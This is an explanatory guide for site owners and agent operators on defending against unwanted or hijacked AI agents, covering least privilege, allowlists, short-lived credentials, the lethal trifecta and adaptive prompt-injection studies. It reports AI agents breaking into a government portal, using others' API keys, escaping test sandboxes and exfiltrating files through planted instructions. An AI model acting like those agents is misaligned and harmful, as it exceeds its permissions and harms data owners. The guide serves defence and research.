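Owners often respond to unwanted agents by trying to block automated visitors. The mildest method is a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid. The internet standard for this file states that its rules are not access authorisation, and a program can ignore them. Stronger methods check for signs of automation, such as the speed of the requests or the network they come from, and turn suspicious visitors away.

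An access control decides whether an account may perform a specific action, while a bot block only tries to identify the kind of visitor and gives everyone who passes the same access. If the form behind a bot block has a flaw, a person with an ordinary browser can still exploit it, and so can many agents, because they also use real browsers. When agents fetch pages through a security scanner or a web archive, as some did, the website's logs show only visits from those services.

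Even a block that worked perfectly would shut out AI agents that a site wants to serve. A hotel site, for example, would lose bookings from agents acting for travellers.

A refusal is useful if the agent can't easily mistake it for a fault. The server should return the "forbidden" code, not a general error, with a sentence that gives the reason and points to the permitted route. If a figure doesn't exist, "not published" is better than an empty table. Some agents will ignore the refusal, so the server has to be safe even when they do.

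### Listing what is reachable

An owner can't protect a service that nobody remembers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends identifying all internet-facing services daily, removing the unnecessary ones, and replacing or removing those that no vendor supports. For a small organisation, the daily check can be a script that compares today's list of names and addresses with yesterday's and emails someone the differences. Each entry should list the person responsible, the software the service runs, and the other machines it can reach. The owner should also search for services from outside the network, because internal records are likely to leave out forgotten test copies.

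The owner can then close some systems on the list to the public. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies urge leaders to question whether each system needs to be exposed, and to isolate those that don't. Most test copies don't need to be exposed, and the owner can switch them off or put them behind a staff login the same day.

Australia's experience suggests that listing exposed systems is easier than securing them. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective security directions under PSPF* records that in July 2024 the government ordered its agencies to identify vulnerable technologies and actively manage the risks. According to iTnews' *Gov to run "stocktake" of all internet-facing systems and services*, they had until June 2025. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reports that all 100 entities covered claimed full compliance. Yet only 22 per cent of government entities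 met the security level the government had required of its main agencies since 2022, and a year after the deadline an AI agent broke into a legacy portal. The stocktake may have missed the portal, or somebody may have listed it and left it running.

On 30 September 2026 the government ordered another stocktake, this time of legacy systems. Playtech's *După incidentul OpenAI, sistemele informatice intră sub lupă*, a Romanian report that cites ABC News, gives the deadline as the end of 2026 for the most significant systems and the end of March 2027 for the rest. Starting with the most important systems is generally sensible, but a public statistics portal, the kind of system the agent broke into, would probably fall in the second group.

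### Forms and the software behind them

The next job is to check and bind every parameter, meaning every value a visitor can send. To check a value, the server compares it with the allowed values, such as years from 2010 to 2025 or codes from the ministry's list of medicines, and rejects anything else. To bind it, the server sends it to the database in a parameterised query, as described earlier. Values that the page fills in itself, such as the output format, need the same treatment because a program can change them just as easily.

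Databases generally won't accept a bound value as the name of a table or column, so the server has to pick those names from a fixed list. Reporting software may also put a visitor's text into a report template, a file name or a command that produces a PDF. Binding in the database doesn't protect these, because each has its own rules for interpreting text. Public descriptions of the Medicare flaw don't include enough detail to tell which kind it was.

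A visitor can also get too much data by submitting valid values. Parameter binding alone would probably not have stopped the queries that collected unpublished totals from the Fire History service. If a form accepts flexible queries, its owner has to decide which combinations of filters and columns to allow.

Whether to use AI to look for such flaws depends on the software the owner runs. A Home Affairs policy advisory tells agencies that they do not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix the fundamentals first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists AI testing of an organisation's own code, under human supervision, as a medium-term action. Leaving AI testing until later suits an agency with hundreds of unpatched commercial products. It suits a custom-built portal less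 well, because no vendor will patch it and finding flaws in its code is the fundamental job. The owner should run the test on an isolated copy, since a testing agent can also go beyond its scope.

Some flaw will probably survive all this, so the reporting software should have as little power as possible. It can run on its own server and use a read-only account to query a copy of the published data that the owner refreshes every night. An intruder could then read public figures and perhaps damage the copy. The owner also has to restrict the software's rights on the server itself, because a read-only database account would not prevent an agent from creating a file there, as the Medicare agent did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that owners should separate internet-facing services from one another and from the corporate network.

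The copy should contain approved totals, not the records behind them. Suppose a portal reports that 212 people in a town take a certain medicine, and 211 when the visitor excludes people over 90. The difference reveals that one resident over 90 takes it, and the neighbours may know who that is. An agent that sends thousands of queries could come across such pairs of totals without looking for them.

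A nightly copy doesn't work for selling hotel rooms, because availability changes by the minute. A booking site can still serve descriptions and photographs from a copy and handle reservations through a small, separate program that can only create bookings.

### Files, keys and request limits

After that, the owner should remove everything the public server doesn't need to answer requests, including old backups, logs, installation notes and unused program files. Passwords belong in a separate store that the web server cannot list or browse. If visitors were ever able to open a file containing a password, the owner has to change the password as well as delete the file, because a web archive or an earlier visitor may have a copy.

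An owner should search its public code, maps and usage logs for access keys and revoke each one it finds, because deleting a key from public view doesn't disable it. Usage logs are easy to forget, but a public log exposed one person's key for the FBI's crime statistics. Revoking a key takes minutes, so an owner who knows of a leaked one should save the record of what it was used to access and when, then revoke it without waiting to finish the search.

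The replacement key needs narrower permissions. If a map has to fetch data from the visitor's browser, its key should give access only to the data shown on the map, so that nobody gains anything by copying it. Or the map can call a small program on the owner's server, which holds the key and answers only requests for that data.

Request limits are a late step because they protect the service more from overload than from intrusion. The attempted attack on the Department of Education came after only nine unusual requests, and almost any reasonable limit would have let them all through. A limit would have helped with the rest of that day's traffic. It should count the work each query causes as well as the number of queries, because a single request covering every school in the country can take more work than a thousand requests for one school each.

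Limits per network address work badly when visitors arrive through a shared service such as a web archive, because the limits either let all the agents through or block the archive's other users. A cap on the total work that anonymous queries can cause is cruder but more dependable. When queries reach the cap, the query form slows down for everyone, but the rest of the site keeps working.

### Retiring what cannot be fixed

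Some portals run on software that nobody can repair. New Zealand's NCSC advises owners to replace or isolate legacy systems where they can, and to manage the others with extra controls and closer monitoring until they can decommission them. The Australian Signals Directorate has also published guidance on managing old systems that includes low-cost measures, according to Insurance Business' *Australia’s cyber posture shows progress*. Interim measures can make it easier to put off replacing a system, so an owner should set a date for decommissioning it when adopting them.

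In the Medicare case, the responsible minister asked for the data to move to data.gov.au, the Australian government's open data platform. Playtech reports that the old portal has since closed and its data has moved to a safer address.

The simplest replacement for a query form is a set of finished tables, because a page that only delivers a file has no query to tamper with. Researchers can then no longer build their own tables, which was probably the reason for the portal, unless the owner also publishes data detailed enough to do this on their own machines.

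### Downloads and a documented interface

Publishing the data in bulk, with a documented interface for small requests, gives agents a permitted way to get the figures. An agent that can download the full table for a year does not need to experiment with the form. The full table also makes it clearer that a missing figure is unpublished. Nigel Phair, a former head of the Australian Federal Police's high-tech crime centre, warned against responding to the breach by locking everything up, according to The Queenslander. The order of 30 September also requires public-facing websites to balance availability with security, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*.

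This could increase traffic, because an agent that needs eight numbers may download a whole database to get them. The table compares the options for 1,000 agents that each need eight figures from one year, out of 20 years of data. All the sizes are invented.

| Route | Data sent | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Form, eight pages of 0.5 MB per agent | 4 GB | 8,000 |
| One file of 300 MB with all 20 years | 300 GB | None |
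| One file of 15 MB per year | 15 GB | None |
| Interface, eight answers of 2 KB per agent | 16 MB | 8,000, or eight if the service stores its answers |

Bulk downloads transfer more data than queries, especially if the owner publishes one enormous file. But they put less load on the owner's server, because every visitor gets the same file and a hosting company can serve stored copies from its own machines, while each query runs on the owner's database. Splitting the data by year or topic removes most of the extra volume, and a date on each file lets a returning program check for changes before downloading it again. A small office that pays for every gigabyte should still set a spending limit with its host.

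A more serious doubt is whether agents will take the permitted route. The Census Bureau and the FBI already let developers sign up for keys to their interfaces, yet agents used other people's keys. Signing up may have been part of the obstacle, since it is hard for an agent without an account or an email address. An owner could let anyone make a modest number of requests without a key and require one only for heavy use.

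Bulk files would not help an agent looking for a figure that the owner doesn't publish. Nobody seems to have measured how much bulk access reduces attempts to break in. An owner could roughly estimate the effect by comparing server logs from the months before and after the files appear, though changes in the agents would make the comparison less reliable. Even if the attempts continued, researchers could still use the files.

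### Text that the public can edit

A data service can also harm visiting agents by passing on text that someone planted in a review, a complaint or another field the public can write to. The official address may make such text more convincing to a model, or to an operator who has allowlisted the site.

An owner's most effective defence is to leave the text out unless a visitor asks for it. A query for the number of complaints about a product can return just the number, with the complaints themselves in a separate download. This removes the danger for most visits, and researchers who want the complaints need only one more step. A hotel site can't do the same with reviews, because travellers want to read them, but it can give agents the price, location and average score in fields that no reviewer can edit.

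If a service has to include text written by the public, its interface should mark that text as unverified and keep it apart from the owner's own data. The label helps the operator's software more than the model, because the software can drop the field or handle it separately before the model reads anything. This is much harder when a web page runs reviews and official notices together.

The owner can also check submissions. Removing hidden characters and invisible formatting does little harm to honest contributors, and length limits leave less room for fake instructions. Searching for suspicious phrases misses many planted instructions, and a strict filter would also delete a genuine complaint about an AI assistant. Holding new submissions for review is more reliable but takes staff time and delays publication. Recording which account submitted each entry lets the owner withdraw everything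 from a bad account at once.

Official advice for agents, such as where to find the downloads, should have a fixed place in the documentation that only staff can edit. The owner can state there that it never gives agents instructions anywhere else. Operators can then tell their agents to ignore any supposedly official notice in a review or record.

Many search pages also repeat the visitor's search term above the results. An attacker can put text into a link to the official site, and the page will display it to any agent that follows the link. Leaving the term out of the page prevents this.

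Planted text can also reach the service owner's agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests using AI, under human supervision, to help analyse the security logs of internet-facing services. Those logs contain text from visitors, and attackers used such text to take over the log-reading agent that Check Point described. An agent that reads logs should therefore be able to raise an alarm but not to change what the server records.

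## Limiting what the agent can reach before it starts

The operator of an agent can decide what the agent is able to request, whereas the owner of a data service decides what its own server will answer. The operator makes most of these decisions before the agent starts. They follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its present task needs. Engineers applied this principle to ordinary software long before agents existed. It suits agents because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the model will behave.

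The first decision is whether the task needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work and to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If the economist wants the same figure from the same table every month, a short script can fetch it, and the script won't drift from the task or follow planted instructions. An agent is worth the extra risk when nobody knows in advance where the figure is.

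### Why a limit in the prompt is not enough

An operator can put the traveller's price limit in the agent's instructions or in the payment system. Both normally work, so the useful comparison is how well each works when the agent drifts from its task or encounters a prompt injection.

If no room under 200 is left, a model with the limit in its prompt may trade off the limit against the request to find a room and choose one at 240. In the office experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents sometimes broke even rules that the user had stated outright. If a planted review claims the traveller has raised the limit, the model has two conflicting statements about the limit in the same text and may act on the wrong one. The payment system receives only an amount and a payee, so it rejects a payment of 240 in both cases.

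OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. Placement matters because an agent may have more than one route to the same effect. If a spending cap is in the booking tool, an agent that also has a browser can still pay on the hotel's own website, whereas a cap on the card covers both routes.

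Defences inside the model have improved greatly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. A separate safeguard stops about 83 per cent of overeager actions before they happen. Anthropic says such measures "shape only what the agent tends to do".

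In a February 2026 exercise, one of the company's researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction didn't look suspicious to the model because it came from its own user. Blocking the outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't read them would have stopped the attack.

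Limits in the prompt are still worth writing, since they take almost no effort and make drift less common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises phrasing a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In tests earlier that year, Claude models were told they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

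A limit set outside the prompt also fails if the agent can change it. An agent that runs under an administrator's account can raise its own limits, and it might well do so if it treats refusals as technical problems. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises operators to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

### The choices in order

The table gives one possible set of limits for the two running examples. All the numbers are invented.

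| Choice | Research agent | Booking agent | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or live system | Downloaded files and a copy of the institute's database | Stored hotel listings, with the live system only for the reservation | Network |
| Read or write | Read-only | Can create one reservation | Database; booking site's permissions |
| Rows and columns | 1,000 rows a query, 50 queries, no names | This traveller's trip only | Database, or a program in front of it |
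| Websites | The ministry and two statistics agencies | One booking site | Network |
| Life of credentials | One hour | Until the room is booked, or one day | The service that issues them |
| Steps, requests, money | 100 steps, 300 requests, no money | 60 steps, one payment of up to 450 | Agent's software; payment card |

An agent that works on a copy of the data can't slow down the ministry's page or run commands on its server, as long as the network blocks access to the live system. Otherwise, an agent that can't find a figure in the copy might try the original. A copy of confidential records needs the same protection as the records themselves, and engineers who make test copies often leave working passwords in them. The booking agent can compare hotels using stored listings and contact the live system only to check availability and make reservations.

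Read-only access rules out the worst accidents, such as the deleted production database mentioned earlier. Anthropic writes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. Agents that have to save their work can use intermediate settings. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or writable without permission to delete.

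The Australian Signals Directorate describes a maintenance agent with write access to nearly everything on a company's machines. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, because its permissions allow it to. Write access to only the program folders would have been enough for the patch and kept the logs safe.

Permissions can also grow without anyone deciding to expand them. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write function to a read-only connector, and recommends keeping new functions off until someone has reviewed them.

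### What one per cent of a database means

Suppose the economist's institute also has a database of 5 million prescription records. With an ordinary read-only account, one query could return all of them. The institute instead gives the agent a role, a database account with a fixed set of permissions, limited to 1,000 rows per query and 50 queries per task. The agent can then read at most 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 rows per task, or 1 per cent of the records, whether it drifts or follows planted text.

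But an attacker would choose which 1 per cent, and 50,000 records of cancer patients would be a serious loss. So limiting the columns matters at least as much as limiting the rows. If the role can't see names, addresses or dates of birth, the stolen records are worth much less. An agent answering a question about spending may not need any individual records. A view, a stored query that shows only part of a database, can give totals by medicine and year and hide everything else.

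The row limit also has to apply across tasks. At 50,000 rows each, 100 tasks could retrieve the whole database, and an operator running agents in parallel could start that many in one afternoon. The role also needs a time limit on each query, because a query that returns a single total may still make the database read all 5 million rows.

Database systems generally let an administrator choose which tables and columns a role can see, but counting queries per task usually requires a small program between the agent and the database. Anthropic's experience suggests keeping that program as simple as possible. In its products, the widely used isolation software held up, but a network filter the company had built itself failed.

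### An allowlist permits more than addresses

For network access, the safest default is to block everything except the destinations the task needs. This can also make an agent easier to use. When Anthropic ran its coding agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with the network blocked by default, the agent asked users for permission 84 per cent less often.

Claude Cowork filtered network traffic with an allowlist, which included Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now treats allowing an address as permitting everything that address can do. The repaired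 filter also checks the access key in each request and rejects any key except the session's own.

The same check would help against drift. A filter that adds the operator's key and removes all others would have blocked the agents' requests for Census Bureau data, which used somebody else's credentials, even if the bureau's address had been on the list.

An operator should be especially careful with sites that fetch other sites. In the statistics cases, agents reached pages through a security scanner and a web archive. An allowlist that includes either one effectively includes much of the web. Sites where strangers can post are also risky, because attackers can use them to plant text for the agent to read and to receive stolen data.

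An agent can still leak data through the web addresses it requests, even if uploads are blocked. If it adds a passport number to the end of an address and requests the page, the site's owner receives the number. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that an AI travel agent should open only addresses that a trusted source has returned, never ones it has put together itself.

A short allowlist prevents a research agent from finding sources its operator didn't know about, which is often the reason for using an agent. The list also needs upkeep. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an outdated one may let an agent reach more than anyone intended. For agents on the open web, it is better to allow wide reading and restrict what the agent knows and can do.

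### Credentials that expire with the task

OpenAI recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that cover only the task and system concerned, rather than long-lived or shared ones. A key that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it in a log a month later. According to CyberScoop, the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommends short-lived credentials, along with a verified identity for each agent.

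A short-lived credential does little to limit the agent itself, because an agent can send 7,200 requests in an hour at two requests a second, the rate seen at the US Department of Education. The credential therefore also has to grant narrow access, and the agent shouldn't hold it if that can be avoided. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the sandbox receives a weaker token for the session. Software outside the sandbox can also add the key to each request as it leaves, so the model can't get at it, whether it is following planted text or acting on its own.

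Expiry also helps with permissions that are checked only once. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a support agent that relies on an approval granted when it started. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can use account functions that should require a new check each time.

OpenAI points out that a token already issued to another service may keep working after the agent has stopped, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. An operator therefore needs to be able to both stop the work and revoke the credentials.

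### Steps, requests and money

If a task normally takes 30 steps, a cap of 100 leaves room for difficulty but still stops an agent stuck in a loop. An agent must share one budget with any agents it starts, or each new one begins with a full allowance. Separate allowances also add up when an operator launches many agents at once. With a cap of 300 requests each, 700 agents could send 210,000 requests to one small service, about as many as the Department of Education received on its worst day. The operator therefore needs a limit on the total requests its agents send to each destination.

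Suppose the traveller wants the booking agent to reserve two nights at under 200 each. The operator can give the agent a single-use card with a limit of 450, which leaves 50 for taxes, or let it use the traveller's stored card, which has a limit of 10,000.

| Situation | Single-use card, cap 450 | Stored card, cap 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one hijacked booking can cost | 450 | 10,000 |
| Most that 20 hijacked bookings can cost | 9,000 | 200,000 |
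| Agent drifts to a room at 240 a night (480) | Refused | Paid |
| Agent drifts to a room at 220 a night (440) | Paid | Paid |
| Card details leak after the booking | Nothing left to spend | Up to the remaining limit |

The 20 bookings come from the earlier estimate of how many agents might follow one planted review. The single-use card reduces the largest possible loss by a factor of about 22, but it doesn't make an attack less likely. The row with the room at 220 shows the drawback of the allowance for taxes. A cap on the total only approximates a limit per night.

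A payment can be under the spending cap and still fall outside the agent's task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Similarly, a fake "deposit" of 450 would be within the single-use card's limit. The card also has to be restricted to paying the booking site, and even then the agent could book the wrong hotel.

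### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Some risks come only from a combination of permissions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things that one agent should not have together: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and the ability to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an injected prompt, so removing any one of them stops the theft. The agent in the Supabase demonstration described earlier had all three.

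Meta turned this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The main difference from Willison's version is that C includes changing something. Willison (2025) welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* because his own rule covers only data theft. Deleting a database or booking an expensive suite can do harm even if no data is stolen.

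Meta's examples match the two agents here. Its web research assistant has A and C, since it can read anything and send requests anywhere. To limit B, it runs in a browser without the user's logins and gets little private information beyond the question itself. Its travel assistant has A and B, so a person confirms each reservation or deposit to limit C.

An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. The economist's agent could first collect public figures from the web. The software would then permanently cut off the agent's outgoing traffic and open the institute's private records. Any text planted in the first phase would remain in the model's context, but the agent would have no direct way to send the records out. Data could still leak if the agent's answer can contain links because, as Willison notes, a link that the user clicks can carry data.

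Many people object that useful agents need all three. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how much the rule restricts agents. An email assistant has all three almost by definition. Meta itself concedes that some of the uses people most want will be hard to fit within the rule, especially agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or doesn't work.

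The objection holds for unsupervised agents with broad access, but an operator can often limit one property without removing it. The hotel needs the traveller's passport number, but the model doesn't need to see it. A separate program can hold the number and pass it to the booking site once the agent has chosen a room. The agent in the earlier example would then have had no passport number to reveal in response to the planted review, though it could still have been misled by the false claim that the other hotels had closed.

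Willison raised a different objection to Meta's rule in a Hacker News comment, posted as simonw. He wrote that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data.

The objection matters even more for drift. An agent that looks up public statistics on the open web has A and C but no private data, so it satisfies Meta's rule. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was apparently this kind of agent. Meta says its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege. An operator who satisfies the rule still has to restrict the agent's websites, requests and credentials.

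### How many companies do this

The most recent figures come from a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), published in August 2026. Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, commissioned it. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the 202 respondents were IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

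Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports that an agent had acted outside its intended scope at 65 per cent of these organisations. The total combines 29 per cent that reported a measurable impact and 36 per cent that caught a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the 29 per cent as a share of the affected companies, but the breakdown in TechInformed shows that it refers to all respondents.

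Only 32.7 per cent of respondents gave their agents least-privilege access, although 94 per cent were at least somewhat confident, and 48.5 per cent very confident, that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 34.2 per cent checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, while 37.6 per cent relied on periodic reviews and 21.3 per cent on standing permissions. About three in ten pilot projects had stalled or ended, and many of those had left live credentials behind.

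EMA's report, as IT Brew quotes it, calls excess access the direct mechanism behind the 65 per cent. The published figures don't establish this, because neither Cequence's announcement nor the press reports compare the incident rate of companies that use least privilege with that of the rest. Such a comparison might even show a higher rate among companies that use least privilege, because companies with stricter controls probably notice more violations.

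As a security vendor, Cequence also benefits from alarming numbers. So does Zenity, which commissioned an earlier survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that survey's finding that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53 per cent of organisations. The two results support the claim that such violations are common among large companies, but neither measures how often a given agent commits one.

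### What developers changed after their own incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, because a test environment run by another company mistakenly had internet access. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had similar trouble in August. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) attributes several cases to an unintended opening, with no malicious aim on the model's part.

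Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to run security tests without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, the keys stay outside the environment, and the tester verifies this setup before every evaluation. Anthropic has also moved its riskier internal tests to stronger isolation. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to sensitive systems. It began most of that work before the July disclosure.

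OpenAI's case was harder, because its models had escaped a sealed environment through a flaw nobody knew about. Mint reports that OpenAI has since introduced more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access, tighter control over access to its models and more monitoring. Meta announced in September that its Muse agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's, and that another system controls its internet access. These descriptions come from the companies and include no measurements of how well these controls work.

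An operator without a security team can copy the simplest of these measures. Before each run, a script inside the agent's environment can try to reach an address that should be blocked and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. This check would catch an internet connection left open by mistake, but not an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models used.

Isolation can also block security monitoring, a problem operators tend to discover late. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams found that their software for monitoring employees' computers couldn't see inside the agent's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

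## Keeping instructions apart from data while the agent runs

Access limits cap the damage an agent can do, but within those limits it still decides what to do after reading text written by strangers. Developers protect this decision by making the model better at ignoring planted instructions, or by changing the software around it so that outside text can't determine which action the agent takes. A more resistant model helps, but attackers who adapt their methods still succeed. Changing the software has stopped attacks more reliably in tests, but the agent completes fewer tasks. Neither approach does much to keep the agent from drifting beyond its task.

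### Training, marking and screening

A developer can train a model to rank instructions by their source. The training data include many documents with planted instructions, and the model learns to carry on with the user's task despite them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are published methods of this kind. An operator who can't retrain the model can change the prompt instead. Spotlighting marks the passages that came from outside, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model reads the request last.

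A classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads each page before the agent does and blocks pages that seem to contain an injection. MELON, another published defence, checks the agent's behaviour by running the task a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the same documents. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the documents, not the user.

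These methods look excellent against a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates as low as 1 per cent for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching on AgentDojo. Planted text had taken over an undefended GPT-4o nearly half the time on the same benchmark. The developers of MetaSecAlign had reported a success rate of 2 per cent against their model.

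Testing against a fixed list of attacks overstates how well these defences work, because they respond to how a text looks. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that filters and markers make it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction but don't change what counts as instruction-like text. A planted review that reads like a hotel's ordinary check-in policy gives a classifier very little to detect.

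### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out to break 12 published defences. Most of the 12 target prompt injection, and the others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules. The attacks all work as a loop. The attacker writes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

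- with calculations on the model's internal values;
- with an attacking model that learned by reinforcement;
- with a search in which a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts;
- with more than 500 people in an online competition.

The tests used the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. The table gives the results of the search attack on defences against prompt injection.

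| Defence | Kind | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with human participants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Adding more classifiers didn't solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers.

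These percentages are the share of scenarios in which a long search eventually found a successful text, not the chance that one planted review will work. The search against classifiers also used the classifier's confidence score, which a stranger posting a review wouldn't normally see. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with one another because the benchmarks differed. The results do show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security.

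Later work mostly agrees. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a set of defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 per cent, well below the rates above 90 per cent in the table. The difference may come from how hard the attackers searched, so any success rate measured with adaptive attacks is better treated as a minimum.

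*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks on models that held secrets, using an attacker that kept adapting its strategy. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each response before it reached the user, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. An operator can use similar code to screen outgoing messages for a traveller's passport number, but it can't recognise a badly chosen hotel.

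### How far the newest models resist

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly academic methods and add-on filters. Developers have since trained their leading models much more heavily to resist injection, and published attacks now rarely work on the best of them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether stronger attackers could still succeed.

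They built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a harmless task and the last tool result contains planted text. The attacker tries to get the agent to make a tool call unrelated to the task. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood pressure and heart rate. The attackers were 16 agents working in pairs. They shared notes and the best attempts so far, and had a total of 320 tries per scenario.

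The attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, succeeded in 34 of the 100 scenarios against Argon itself and 90 against the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. They succeeded in 99 against three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With 150 tries instead of 320, they succeeded in 13 scenarios against Argon.

The attacker's strength mattered a great deal. In the main comparison, none of three smaller Gemini models successfully attacked Argon when given 150 tries. In a separate run, the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in only about 3 per cent of scenarios. Argon, the hardest model to attack, therefore currently resists most attackers who use weaker models. That protection will probably erode as attackers gain access to comparable models.

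Some features of the test make Argon look weaker than it would be in a product. Google switched off the defences it runs outside the model. The attacker's goal was also harmless, which gave the model no reason to be suspicious, whereas real attackers usually want something harmful. Kurakin and colleagues reply that a model shouldn't make unrelated calls at all, and that several harmless steps can add up to an attack. In a smaller test with the outside defences switched on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with 25 tries at each.

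The main test also makes resistance to attack look stronger because its attackers started with a fixed set of strategies. When Kurakin and colleagues instead let the attackers start with an empty set and add to it, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacks fell from 35 to 5 per cent.

Someone who plants a hotel review can privately test different versions on the same commercial model and post one that worked. The text should succeed less often in practice than in testing, because the tests won't match the traveller's exact request. An operator should still choose the most resistant model available, since that requires no change to the rest of the agent. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on hardening the model alone, and this is more persuasive because it comes from the company whose models they attacked.

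### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, instead assumes that a model will sometimes obey planted text, and designs the software so that obeying it achieves little. Its system, CaMeL, builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

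1. The planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and attaches a label that records where the email came from and who may read it.
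3. The reading model looks for Bob's address in the email. It has to answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the answer inherits the email's label. The planning model can refer to the variable but never sees what it contains.
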